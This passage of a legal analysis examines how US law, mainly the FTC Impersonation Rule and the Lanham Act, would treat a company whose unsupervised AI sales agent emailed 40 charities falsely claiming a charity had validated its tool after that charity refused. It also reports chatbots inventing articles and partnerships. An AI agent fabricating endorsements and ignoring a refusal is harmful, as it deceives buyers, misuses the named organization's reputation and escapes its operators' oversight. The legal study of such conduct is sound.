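The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an endorsement that an AI agent invented. The Cox Media Group case concerned what an AI service could do, and the earlier Rytr case was against the supplier of an AI writing tool. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters about violations of the reviews rule, gives more ordinary examples, such as paying employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* covers a different kind of AI deception. Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, companies that steer a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws risk deceiving consumers.

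The law firm Davis+Gilbert, in *Agentic AI in Advertising* (2026), expects regulators to treat an AI system's decisions as the company's own, whether or not a human intended them. It mentions agents that create fake testimonials and send them out without approval. The firm calls the question of responsibility unsettled, but its prediction is fairly safe for Section 5, because the FTC would not need a new legal theory for AI to bring the case. The staff guidance on the reviews rule already takes this approach to AI-generated avatars. Companies may use them in marketing, but the rule prohibits fake testimonials from avatars just as it prohibits them from actors.

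## The FTC rule against false claims of affiliation, and its penalties

The FTC's Impersonation Rule fits Larkspur's emails much better than its rule on testimonials. Formally the Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses (16 CFR Part 461), it took effect on April 1, 2024. Nearly everything it forbids was already illegal under Section 5. The rule matters because it makes it easier for the FTC to get customers their money back and lets the agency ask for civil penalties.

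### What the rule forbids

The rule bars a company from falsely posing as a business or government body, and from misrepresenting its "affiliation with, including endorsement or sponsorship by", a business, a government body or one of their officers. The false statement must be material and made in or affecting commerce, but it can be implied. In the FTC's example, a caller says "I'm calling from the Clerk's Office" to suggest a connection with a court. Larkspur's agent wrote in Larkspur's own name, so only the ban on false affiliation matters here.

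The text in Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 461* defines a business as any entity that provides goods or services, "including not-for-profit entities", so Harbour Relief counts as one. "Officer" includes executives, officials, employees and agents, so a claim that one of Harbour Relief's caseworkers recommends the tool would also be covered. "Materially" means likely to affect a person's choice of goods or services, or their conduct regarding them. Harbour Relief's supposed approval would probably meet that test.

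"Validated" is plainly a claim of endorsement, and many readers would infer approval from "deploying" too. The word "including" in the rule makes endorsement a form of affiliation, so Larkspur would have difficulty arguing that an endorsement breaks the rule only if it suggests some tie between the two organizations. The FTC's examples of prohibited conduct also include messaging "an individual or entity" while posing as a business's "endorsee".

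If the agent had written that Larkspur was "in talks with" Harbour Relief, the rule would be a weaker basis for a case. Companies talk to many organizations they never work with, so a reader might not infer any affiliation. The FTC could still rely on Section 5.

The Impersonation Rule probably does not cover claims about an organization that the agent made up, because such an organization provides no goods or services. The Endorsement Guides do cover imaginary endorsers. But an agent could break the rule without naming a business, since the FTC's examples include callers who claim to be from "card member services" or "the car dealership". The parallel ban for government bodies also matters to a company like Larkspur, because an agent selling a benefits screener might well claim that a city's housing department had approved it.

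### Why the FTC included endorsements

The FTC gave its reasons in a statement of basis and purpose, published with the rule in the Federal Register (2024), and relied largely on its own past cases. In its impersonation cases, it had most often alleged that defendants lied about who they were to get money or personal information. It had alleged false claims of affiliation, endorsement or approval nearly as often. In its experience, both kinds of claim affected whether people trusted the sender. A rule against impostors alone would also have been easy to avoid, since a seller could claim a charity's approval instead of pretending to be the charity.

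More than a dozen commenters wanted the rule to protect nonprofits, and none opposed it. Some thought nonprofits were especially exposed to false endorsement claims because they often give out awards and seals of approval. Others feared that impostors would exploit donors' goodwill.

Several commenters worried that the rule would punish innocent conduct. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an educational nonprofit, thought the draft would literally forbid attending a Halloween party dressed as a Microsoft executive. William MacLeod objected that some false impersonations, such as fictional scenes in television advertisements, are too unbelievable to deceive anyone. The FTC responded by adding requirements that the falsehood be material and in or affecting commerce. It also made clear that the rule does not cover parody, political speech or other non-commercial speech.

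These changes protect people who mislead nobody, but not a company that misleads its customers by mistake. The Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry group that fights online abuse, had asked the FTC to limit the rule to people with "clear intent and specific knowledge". The FTC refused because the FTC Act has no such requirement and the agency saw no evidence that the rule needed one. It pointed out that it would still have to prove knowledge to obtain civil penalties.

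The FTC expected honest companies to have no trouble with the rule. It wrote that compliance would take no professional skills "other than honesty and integrity". That was a reasonable assumption when people wrote or at least read the sales pitches, but it is less so when a company's AI agent writes to strangers unsupervised. Even if all of Larkspur's managers were honest, the company could still break the rule 40 times.

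### Stopping the emails and refunding customers

The FTC could first ask a federal court for an injunction to stop Larkspur from making the false claim. In urgent cases, a court can issue a temporary restraining order and freeze a defendant's assets while the case continues. The FTC would not need to prove that Larkspur knew about the claim to get any of these orders.

The rule matters more for refunds. For about 40 years, the FTC obtained money for consumers by asking courts for it alongside an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had been using did not allow this. Without a rule violation, the FTC must now first obtain a final cease-and-desist order through its own proceedings, and the order may not become final until an appeal is decided. Then it must sue in federal court and prove that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

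If a company has broken a rule such as the Impersonation Rule, the FTC can sue it directly in federal court under section 19 of the FTC Act. The company is liable for the injury its violation caused, regardless of what it knew. This matters for AI agents because a company may not know what its agent has claimed. Nobody at Larkspur knew about the claim, so the FTC would struggle to prove dishonesty, but under the Impersonation Rule it doesn't have to.

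Under section 19, a court can cancel contracts, order refunds and award damages, but it can't award punitive damages. If all three paying charities had received the false claim, the FTC could ask the court to cancel their contracts and refund the $15,000 they pay in a year. Larkspur could argue that a charity would have signed up anyway, or that the tool was worth at least part of the price.

### The theoretical maximum penalty

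Civil penalties are separate from redress and go to the government. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2026). The FTC set this figure in January 2025. Agencies normally raise their penalties for inflation every year. The Federal Maritime Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026) that agencies had no cost-of-living adjustment to apply for 2026, so it kept its own penalties unchanged.

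If each of the 40 emails is a separate violation, Larkspur's theoretical maximum is 40 × $53,088, or $2,123,520. That is more than 140 times what the three charities pay in a year. Each email counts whether or not a charity believed it, so an agent that can write thousands of emails in a day could raise the maximum very quickly.

A real penalty would almost certainly be much lower. The FTC Act requires a court to consider the company's culpability, any earlier violations, its ability to pay and the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business. Larkspur is a first offender that was careless but did not plan to deceive anyone, and it earned little from the emails. It could also argue that emails that never arrived should not count. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) describes $53,088 as the most the FTC can seek in litigation,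 and a company that settles may agree to pay far less. The maximum is mainly useful to the FTC as leverage in a negotiation.

### What a company knows if it never reads the emails

To obtain penalties, the FTC must prove, as under the testimonials rule, that the company had actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied" by objective circumstances, that the act was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known.

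It would be easier to prove that Larkspur knew about the rule than that it knew the emails were deceptive. The FTC published the rule in 2024, and any sensible manager would know that a company may not claim a customer it doesn't have. But nobody at Larkspur had read the emails or Harbour Relief's refusal.

Larkspur's best argument is that implied knowledge still requires the company to have actually known. On this reading, a court may infer that knowledge from the circumstances despite the company's denials, but may not penalize the company merely for failing to find out. The FTC used the words "should have known" in part of its testimonials rule, but the penalty provision does not contain them. Failing to read the emails would then be negligence, which is not enough for a penalty.

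The FTC would reply that the circumstances are supposed to be objective, so Larkspur can't escape by keeping its staff away from its mailbox. The mailbox held the refusal and copies of all 40 emails. Larkspur also had general warnings that AI systems make things up. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center, collected such warnings from several AI companies' terms in its comments to the FTC about AI accuracy. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its terms to evaluate outputs for accuracy. By late 2026, Larkspur could also have read about the AI Village agents' invented endorsements.

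The general warnings are weaker evidence than the refusal. They show that a reasonable company would have expected some false statements, but not that it would have known about this one. A similar distinction helped OpenAI in the Walters case, although that was a defamation case with a different standard. The refusal proves knowledge of this statement only if a court treats a message that software has received and processed as something the company knew. A court could do that fairly easily under the employee theory. Under the instrument theory, the FTC would need to argue that Larkspur deliberately avoided the truth, which usually requires more than carelessness, for example a manager who suspected that the agent was inventing customers and decided not to check.

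On the original facts, the FTC would have a good case for refunds and a doubtful one for penalties. No court appears to have decided what "knowledge fairly implied" means for a company whose AI agent wrote the deceptive statement. The uncertainty about penalties would mostly disappear if Harbour Relief complained to a manager and the emails continued. If Larkspur had arranged for the same AI agent to answer complaints, a court might be less willing to accept that the company knew nothing, because the company would have removed its most obvious way of finding out.

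### Enforcement so far

The FTC has mostly used the rule against scams. On October 29, 2026, it announced that it had secured more than $80 million in redress since the rule took effect, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). Mendoza (2026), in *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers*, counts 14 enforcement actions. That averages nearly $6 million per action, far more than Larkspur's $15,000. The FTC also has many larger targets, since people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026).

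In April 2026, the FTC obtained a temporary restraining order against a California student loan debt relief company, which it accused of breaking the Impersonation Rule, among other laws (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). The FTC and Nevada also accused a tax-debt business of sending letters that looked like official Internal Revenue Service notices. GALA's *FTC and Nevada AG Crack Down on Deceptive Tax Debt Relief Scams* reports that the business told recipients they had been "flagged" for possible enforcement, and that many called it in a panic. According to GALA's *Lead Generation Scams in Healthcare*, the FTC has also sued Mercury Marketing for posing as addiction-treatment clinics in search advertisements and diverting callers to itself and its affiliates.

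A case about selling ways out of timeshares, which are shared rights to use a holiday property, is closer to Larkspur's because the sellers falsely claimed affiliation with timeshare companies in sales letters and in-person presentations. Mondaq (2026) reports that a court ordered $95 million in redress and a $45 million civil penalty. But the complaint relied on the FTC Act, the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule on door-to-door sales and two Wisconsin laws, as the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* explains, so the case does not interpret the Impersonation Rule. The sellers had also withheld promised refunds and told customers that they could not cancel, so it is unclear how much of the money was due to the false affiliation.

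None of these defendants resembles a software company with a real product and an agent that invented a customer. The rule's wording allows the FTC to bring such a case, but its past cases give little reason to expect one over 40 emails. The FTC would be more likely to notice a larger campaign, or one aimed at older people or patients.

In *FTC Enforcement Priorities* (2026), the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (AGG) expects false claims of government or business affiliation to remain a priority for the FTC and thinks the agency prefers laws that carry civil penalties. In September, the FTC asked for comments on whether to update the Impersonation Rule or take other action against online platforms whose advertising systems may help impersonation scams spread. It did not propose specific changes, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address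 Platforms' Role* (2026). The announcement concerned platforms that optimize advertising, so any resulting change might not affect private sales emails.

### The proposed policy statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC issued the proposed policy statement on AI accuracy that also dealt with state laws. President Trump had required the statement in a December 2025 executive order, and the commissioners voted 2-0 to publish it, according to the FTC (2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the statement with the FTC's earlier work on AI, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what AI products could do.

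The FTC's premise is that AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to answer accurately. A company may therefore deceive its users if it secretly steers a system towards another objective, such as an ideological one. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could avoid this by disclosing what its system is designed to do, but a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. The law firm thinks companies that fine-tune or deploy other companies' models would also face some risk.

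Larkspur probably could not defend itself by calling the sentence about Harbour Relief a hallucination. It could quote the FTC's view that hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology do not by themselves raise Section 5 concerns, although a company may break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. But the FTC was discussing whether an AI company deceives the users of its system when the system makes an error. The 40 charities were not using Larkspur's agent, and nobody had promised them anything about its accuracy. They received a specific false claim in an advertisement for a different product.

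Many commenters opposed the proposal. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did the same. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

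The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) supports a national policy on AI but thinks this proposed statement needs substantial revision. It says the statement gives little practical guidance on which practices would be illegal. It also argues that the First Amendment protects the choices companies make when they train a model, and that the FTC could not punish a chatbot's answers merely for ideological bias. ICLE knows of no state law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and the FTC Act.

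These objections would not help Larkspur much even if the FTC accepted all of them. ICLE agrees that the FTC can act against false factual claims in advertising and marketing, because commercial speech has less constitutional protection. "Harbour Relief has validated our tool" is a factual claim in a sales email, and the FTC would not have to judge anyone's ideology to show that it is false.

The comment period ended on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. A final statement would not bind courts, and ICLE expects them to give it little deference. The 1983 test for deception and the Impersonation Rule remain much more important for Larkspur's emails.

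### Nonprofit deployers and private lawsuits

The rule protects nonprofits from false claims of affiliation, but the FTC usually cannot sue a nonprofit that makes such claims. Its authority over corporations covers only those organized to carry on business for their own or their members' profit. When the FTC included nonprofits in the rule's definition of a business, it acknowledged this limit and explained that for-profit companies might impersonate nonprofits. If Larkspur were a genuine charity, the FTC would probably have no case against it, even though the 40 recipients would have been misled in the same way.

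The exemption has limits. A trade association that serves its members' profits can fall within the FTC's authority, and a company cannot avoid the law merely by registering as a charity while its owners keep the money. The FTC could also sue a for-profit firm that a charity hired for outreach if the firm itself broke the rule.

The rule also may not cover charitable fundraising, because its definition of "materially" concerns only goods or services, and a donor who gives to a hunger appeal is not buying anything. An AI agent that falsely told donors that Harbour Relief supported an appeal might therefore fall outside the rule even if a for-profit company had deployed it. Sage could have argued both that it was a nonprofit and that the AI Village emails were not commercial speech. State authorities may have more power over charities, and the rule leaves in place state laws that are consistent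 with it.

Neither Harbour Relief nor the recipients can sue under the rule. When the FTC announced the rule, Richard Bryan, a New York lawyer, commented that it would be much more effective if victims could enforce it, because fraud claims were too unwieldy to be much use. Harbour Relief can report Larkspur to the FTC, but it can't make the FTC act, and any refunds would go to the charities that paid for the tool.

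The International Trademark Association and the Toy Association asked the FTC to make sure the rule would not weaken trademark owners' rights under the Lanham Act. The FTC confirmed in the Federal Register that the rule does not diminish other remedies that are at least as strong. Harbour Relief can therefore bring its own claim over the use of its name, whether or not the FTC pursues Larkspur.

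## The named organization's claim under the Lanham Act

Section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act gives Harbour Relief a claim of its own, because the section covers more than sellers who copy a rival's brand. A company violates it by using a name or a false statement of fact in commerce, in connection with goods or services, in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether someone else is affiliated with the company, or sponsors or approves of what it offers. Larkspur's emails fall within this wording because "Harbour Relief has validated our tool" is a statement about approval. It is less certain that Harbour Relief would gain much by winning.

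### What Harbour Relief has to prove

*Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025) lists three elements of the claim. The plaintiff must own a valid mark, the defendant must have used it in commerce without consent, and the use must be likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of the defendant's goods.

An organization's name can be a mark, and section 43(a) protects it even without registration. Harbour Relief would have to show that its name distinguishes it from other charities. "Relief" alone describes what many charities do, but the full name is distinctive enough that Larkspur would gain little by disputing the point.

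None of the elements concerns what the defendant knew or intended. The defendant can therefore be liable even if only software had read the refusal, as under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Charities and companies can both sue, because the section gives a claim to "any person" likely to suffer damage. In *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), the Ninth Circuit largely upheld a judgment for an environmental group whose opponents had set up a corporation under its name. A charity can also be sued. The FTC usually cannot act against a nonprofit deployer, but the Lanham Act has no such exemption, so Harbour Relief could still sue if Larkspur were a charity.

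### Whether the recipients would be confused

Courts assess likely confusion with lists of factors that vary somewhat around the country. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, uses eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961):

- the strength of the plaintiff's mark
- the similarity of the two marks
- how close the two parties' products are in the market
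- the likelihood that the plaintiff will expand into the defendant's market
- actual confusion
- the defendant's good faith
- the quality of the defendant's product
- the sophistication of the buyers

Some of these factors fit Larkspur's emails poorly because they compare two similar brands. Larkspur used Harbour Relief's exact name to refer to Harbour Relief, and no reader would think that the charity had made the software. The confusion is about whether the charity approved it. The parties' closeness in the market still helps Harbour Relief, because people would value an anti-poverty charity's opinion of a benefits screener.

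Sophisticated buyers are normally less likely to be confused, because they notice small differences between brands. But careful reading would not have revealed that Harbour Relief had refused. A manager who knows what validation involves might even be more impressed by the claim than a casual reader.

Harbour Relief does not have to prove that anyone was actually confused, though evidence of actual confusion is persuasive. One of the three paying charities could testify that it believed the email. A call from another charity asking Harbour Relief how it liked the tool would also help, although Larkspur could argue that asking shows doubt rather than confusion.

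Courts consider intent under the good-faith factor. Nobody at Larkspur chose to use the charity's name, so a court might treat this factor as neutral or hold the lack of supervision against Larkspur. If Larkspur let the agent continue after Harbour Relief complained, the factor would clearly favor the charity.

*Famous Horse v. 5th Avenue Photo* (2010) is a close precedent, though it did not involve AI. The owner of a chain of discount clothing stores had bought jeans from a supplier and found that they were counterfeit. It alleged that the supplier then told other retailers that the chain was a satisfied customer. The Second Circuit allowed the trademark claim to proceed because other retailers could take the statement to mean that the chain approved of the jeans. Harbour Relief's case is stronger on the facts because it had never been a customer.

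The word "satisfied" mattered in that case because a business can buy something without approving of it. "Validated" is therefore a better basis for Harbour Relief's claim than "deploying", which implies approval only because charities seldom deploy software they think is poor. If the agent had written only that Larkspur was "in talks with" Harbour Relief, Harbour Relief would find it much harder to show confusion about approval.

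### Naming a real client

The Lanham Act does not stop a company from naming its real customers. Under nominative fair use, a company may use another organization's name to refer to that organization, as long as the use doesn't create confusion about sponsorship or affiliation. If Harbour Relief had used the tool, Larkspur could say so without permission, unless their contract forbade it.

The Second Circuit adds three factors to the eight from Polaroid when it considers this kind of use. A brief by the AI search company Perplexity, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026), lists them: whether the defendant needed the name to identify the product or service, whether it used no more of the mark than necessary, and whether it did anything else to suggest sponsorship or endorsement. A software company that writes "Harbour Relief uses our tool"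 in plain text does well on all three if the statement is true, but one that puts the charity's logo at the top of its sales emails does worse on the second and third.

Courts disagree about how nominative fair use works. The Ninth Circuit uses its own three-part test in place of the usual confusion factors, while the Third Circuit treats the doctrine as a defense that the defendant must establish. Larkspur would lose under either approach because, although it needed Harbour Relief's name to make the statement, the statement was a false claim of endorsement.

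### The invented news articles in Cohere

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is the main American ruling so far on trademarks in text that an AI system invented. Fourteen publishers, including The Atlantic, Forbes and Politico, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that develops and licenses language models. Its Command models have a feature that looks up outside sources before answering. The publishers alleged that with this feature off, Command often answered a request for a particular article by inventing the entire text and presenting it under the publisher's name.

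Cohere asked the court to dismiss several claims, including the trademark claims, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on November 13, 2025. *Cited and Indicted* (2025), by the law firm Thompson Coburn, describes her refusal to dismiss the trademark claims as the most novel part of the case.

Cohere argued that it had not used the marks in commerce because its customers paid for access to the models, not for any particular answer, and each answer went to a single user. McMahon asked instead whether consumers had seen the marks in connection with a commercial transaction. The publishers alleged that they had, because the marks appeared in a free trial that Cohere offered to win paying customers. She also accepted that invented articles could divert readers and subscriptions from the publishers. Larkspur would therefore probably fail if it argued that its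 emails were private, since each one included a request to subscribe.

Cohere also objected that the publishers had not identified any real consumer who was confused. Their examples came from their own investigators. McMahon did not require more at this stage, partly because the marks were identical to the publishers' own, which made it unnecessary to go through the Polaroid factors. She also thought confusion was plausible because users could not easily tell that an article was invented, and because the publishers had licensed their work to other AI companies, so a reader might assume that Cohere had a license too. Similarly, a false claim like Larkspur's is believable because charities do adopt software and let its makers say so.

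Finally, Cohere argued nominative fair use, saying it had used the names only to identify the articles that users requested. The publishers answered that by this logic anyone could put Chanel's name on handbags that Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed with them that the doctrine does not let a company falsely attribute its own goods to someone else. She wrote in the heading of this part of her order that the doctrine does not apply, but in the text she was only "doubtful" that it applied and left the final answer for later.

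The ruling is a limited precedent for Harbour Relief. McMahon assumed that the publishers' allegations were true, and a trial court's order does not bind other courts. The publishers' complaint was also about passing off, in which a company presents its own product as someone else's. Larkspur used its own name and made up an endorsement. Section 43(a) covers both, but McMahon's reasoning about diverted readers does not apply here because Larkspur did not compete with Harbour Relief for anything.

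The case may soon produce a more substantial decision. Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide claims on the evidence without a trial, are due on December 18, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026).

### Britannica's suits

Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster have made similar claims. Britannica (2025) accused Perplexity of displaying invented content beside the two companies' trademarks. In March 2026 the companies also sued OpenAI, after it rebuffed their approach about a license (Fortune, 2026). They want a permanent injunction to stop OpenAI from using their material.

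The complaint against OpenAI, as quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait*, alleges that ChatGPT makes up content and also leaves out parts of real articles without disclosing it. The plaintiffs allege that users will think the plaintiffs approved the shortened text. An AI agent writing sales emails could do much the same with a charity's reply. If it quoted a sentence in which Harbour Relief wished Larkspur well but left out the refusal that followed, every quoted word would be genuine, but readers would still be misled about Harbour Relief's approval.

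The law firm Reed Smith notes that this kind of claim does not depend on copyright. It could succeed even if a court found that the AI company had trained its model lawfully, and it could reach both developers and the deployers that show branded AI output to their users. No court seems to have tested the theory yet. AI Law Wiki's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v OpenAI Inc* listed no rulings as of April 2026, and there appear to have been none since, as of early December. Britannica sued Anthropic on December 4, but the claims described in Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic* (2026) concern copying.

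### CNN's claim about an invented partnership

CNN's lawsuit against Perplexity is closer to Larkspur's case because it concerns a claimed partnership. Earlier complaints against Perplexity were about content wrongly attributed to news organizations, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. CNN's *Complaint* (2026), filed in New York on May 28, also alleges that Perplexity's chatbot claimed a business relationship that did not exist. Asked about Comet Plus, a Perplexity subscription, the chatbot described a "premium news bundle" with CNN among the launch partners. CNN says that no Perplexity subscriber could get CNN's premium content through that bundle.

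Perplexity replied in August that the answer was accurate. By CNN's account, the two companies negotiated terms for a Comet Plus partnership, effective October 1, 2025, and later ended the arrangement. Perplexity argues that CNN was therefore a launch partner, and that the chatbot said nothing more. It adds that CNN has identified only one such answer, and that a trademark owner must show likely confusion among "an appreciable number of ordinarily prudent purchasers".

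The argument about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because a person who asks what a subscription includes would probably take a list of partners to be current. Past dealings can make a statement literally defensible and still leave readers confused about the present relationship. But Perplexity can at least point to past dealings, while Larkspur has only a refusal. Larkspur also sent its claim to 40 charities, a fifth of everyone it wrote to, so Harbour Relief could more easily show that an appreciable number of buyers were likely to be misled.

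Perplexity also wants to shift responsibility for its chatbot's output to users. In response to CNN's copyright claims, it argues that users' questions, not any act by Perplexity, start the process that produces an answer. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune have also sued Perplexity, over both copyright and trademarks. They responded in May 2026 that the company can't blame users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

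A British judge has rejected a similar argument about trademarks. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI because Stability's image generator sometimes produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. Stability argued that its users had generated the pictures and that the watermarks were not its own commercial communication. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reports that Justice Smith ruled against Stability on these points, at least for some of the images. Larkspur could not make the argument, because its agent wrote to the charities unprompted.

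No American court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether an AI system's false claim of partnership violates the Lanham Act. Perplexity's motion against CNN could produce the first such decision.

### Trademark dilution

CNN and Britannica also rely on the part of the Lanham Act that protects famous marks against dilution. The owner must show that the defendant's use is likely to weaken the mark's distinctiveness (blurring) or harm its reputation (tarnishment), but doesn't have to show confusion.

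Harbour Relief probably could not claim dilution, because the general public throughout the United States must widely recognize the mark. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, applied this requirement to seven marks owned by the publisher Ziff Davis, which had sued OpenAI. He allowed the dilution claim to continue only for Mashable. The other six marks belonged to publications such as CNET and PCMag, whose websites averaged between 3.2 million and 23.9 million visitors a month. Ziff Davis had described how well known the publications were but had not shown that the marks themselves were well known. A better complaint might have saved the claim for some of these marks. The American Red Cross might meet the requirement, but a charity known mainly to other charities would have no realistic chance.

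### When the sender charges nothing

The Lanham Act covers only uses of a name in connection with goods or services. Larkspur sells a tool for $5,000 a year, so its outreach clearly meets this condition. Outreach for a free product, a petition or a political campaign is harder to classify, and the appeals courts disagree about it.

The broadest view of what counts as a service comes from *United We Stand America v. United We Stand, America New York* (1997). The plaintiff, which had grown out of Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign, sued a New York group that was using nearly the same name. The Second Circuit held that organizing, seeking support and endorsing candidates were services even though nobody paid for them. Under this view, a campaign could be liable if its AI agent recruits volunteers by falsely claiming a charity's support.

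*Bosley Medical Institute v. Kremer* (2005) reads the statute more narrowly. Michael Kremer, an unhappy customer of Bosley, a hair-restoration company, criticized it on a website whose address was the company's name. He sold nothing and earned nothing from the site. The Ninth Circuit asked whether he was offering services that competed with Bosley's, and held that he had not used the name in connection with goods or services. A wider reading would have exposed much consumer criticism to trademark suits.

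In *Radiance Foundation v. NAACP* (2015), an anti-abortion group distorted the name of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, in an article accusing it of supporting abortion. The group's website also had a donation button. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighboring states, found the link between the article and the fundraising too weak to support a Lanham Act claim. It also saw little risk that readers would think the NAACP had sponsored an article attacking it.

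The two narrower decisions protect people who use a name to criticize its owner. An agent that invents an endorsement instead uses the name to make its own offer more attractive. Such an email also has the link that was missing in Radiance, because the supposed endorsement is a reason to accept the offer. A nonprofit that gives away software would still have a serious defense in the Ninth Circuit if its software did not compete with anything the named organization provides. But applying Bosley's rule about criticism to false claims of support would stretch the decision.

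### False advertising

Section 43(a)(1)(B) prohibits false statements in "commercial advertising or promotion" about the nature, characteristics or qualities of goods, services or commercial activities. The sentence about Harbour Relief arguably qualifies, since it states that the tool has passed an outside check and that a charity is using it. But a false advertising claim suits Harbour Relief less well than a false endorsement claim.

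The difficulty is who may sue. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the printer maker Lexmark had allegedly told companies that it was illegal to use a supplier's microchips to refurbish Lexmark toner cartridges. The Supreme Court let the supplier sue even though it did not compete directly with Lexmark. Under the Court's test, a plaintiff must be protecting a commercial interest in its reputation or sales, and its injury must flow directly from the deception. That normally happens when deceived customers take their business away from the plaintiff.

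A charity that competes for donations and grants might persuade a court that its reputation is a commercial interest. The second condition is harder to meet because Larkspur's emails were flattering to Harbour Relief. Few donors would stop giving to the charity because it supposedly endorsed a piece of software, although they might if the software gave poor families wrong advice about their benefits.

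A rival software company is a more natural plaintiff. If it also offered a screener to the three paying charities and lost the sales because of the false claim, it would have the kind of injury the Court described. Lexmark excludes buyers whom a supplier has misled, so the charities cannot sue under this section and must bring any claims under other laws.

The emails must also amount to advertising or promotion. Many courts start from *Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics* (1994), which requires commercial speech that is meant to influence buyers and reaches enough of the relevant market. In *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi* (2002), the Second Circuit held that 27 spoken remarks by shop staff were not enough in a market of thousands of customers. The court looked for an organized campaign to penetrate the market.

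But reaching only a few recipients can be enough when there are few buyers. In *Seven-Up v. Coca-Cola* (1996), the Fifth Circuit treated a sales presentation to 11 bottlers as advertising or promotion. In *Coastal Abstract Service v. First American Title* (1999), the Ninth Circuit thought a presentation to one buyer might suffice in a sufficiently small market.

Forty emails therefore fall somewhere in the middle. They reached a tiny share of the market if it includes every American charity, but a larger share if it includes only charities that might buy a benefits screener. Larkspur could argue that only a fifth of its emails contained the claim and that nobody planned it. A court would probably care more that all 200 emails belonged to one sales campaign and that 40 of them made the false statement in writing, unlike scattered remarks in a shop. Harbour Relief avoids this dispute if it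 relies on false endorsement, because the advertising or promotion requirement appears only in the second half of the section.

### What a court could order

Harbour Relief would most likely want an injunction. A plaintiff must normally prove irreparable harm to get one, but since 2020 courts have had to presume that harm once a Lanham Act violation is proven. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. Early in a case, a court can grant a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff shows that it will probably win. Harbour Relief should also ask the court to order Larkspur to write to the 40 charities and correct the claim.

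Money is harder to obtain. The Act allows a plaintiff to recover its own losses, and a court may increase that award up to threefold. The increase depends on a proven loss, however, and Harbour Relief would struggle to show what the emails cost it. It lost no sales, so it would have to find donors who gave less or grant-makers who withdrew. It could more easily prove the cost of staff time spent answering questions and correcting the record. It has no standard endorsement fee that a court could use to measure its loss, since a charity that turns down a product would not have sold its approval. The Act's fixed statutory damages do not apply, because they cover only counterfeit marks and certain abuses of domain names.

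The Act also lets a plaintiff recover the defendant's profits when that is fair. In *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020), factories in China had put counterfeit Romag fasteners on handbags they made for Fossil, and Romag said Fossil had done little to prevent it. A jury found that Fossil had acted with callous disregard for Romag's rights but not willfully. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in such a case does not have to prove willfulness to recover profits, though the defendant's state of mind remains an important consideration.

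Fossil and Larkspur both delegated work and failed to check it. A court could treat Larkspur's failure to read its mailbox as the same sort of disregard, especially since the mailbox contained the refusal. Or it could decide that ordinary carelessness by a first offender does not justify an award of profits.

Larkspur's profits are small. Harbour Relief would only have to prove Larkspur's sales, which are $15,000 a year, and Larkspur would then have to prove its costs. If serving the three charities cost $9,000, the profit would be $6,000. Larkspur would also deny that the false claim had won it those customers.

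*Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* (2025) could matter if Larkspur belonged to a group of companies. A lower court had awarded Dewberry Engineers almost $43 million by counting the profits of Dewberry Group's affiliates, which Dewberry Engineers had not sued. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a "defendant's profits" are only the defendant's own. If a sister company signed the contracts and collected the money, Harbour Relief would be wise to sue that company too. The Court did not decide whether a judge may look beyond a company's stated profits when they do not reflect its true gain.

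A court can award attorney's fees only in exceptional cases, so a successful lawsuit could easily cost Harbour Relief more than it recovered. A letter from its lawyer is a better first step because it costs little and may stop the emails. If they continue, Harbour Relief will have a stronger case for profits and fees.

### Heifer and the AI Village's free tool

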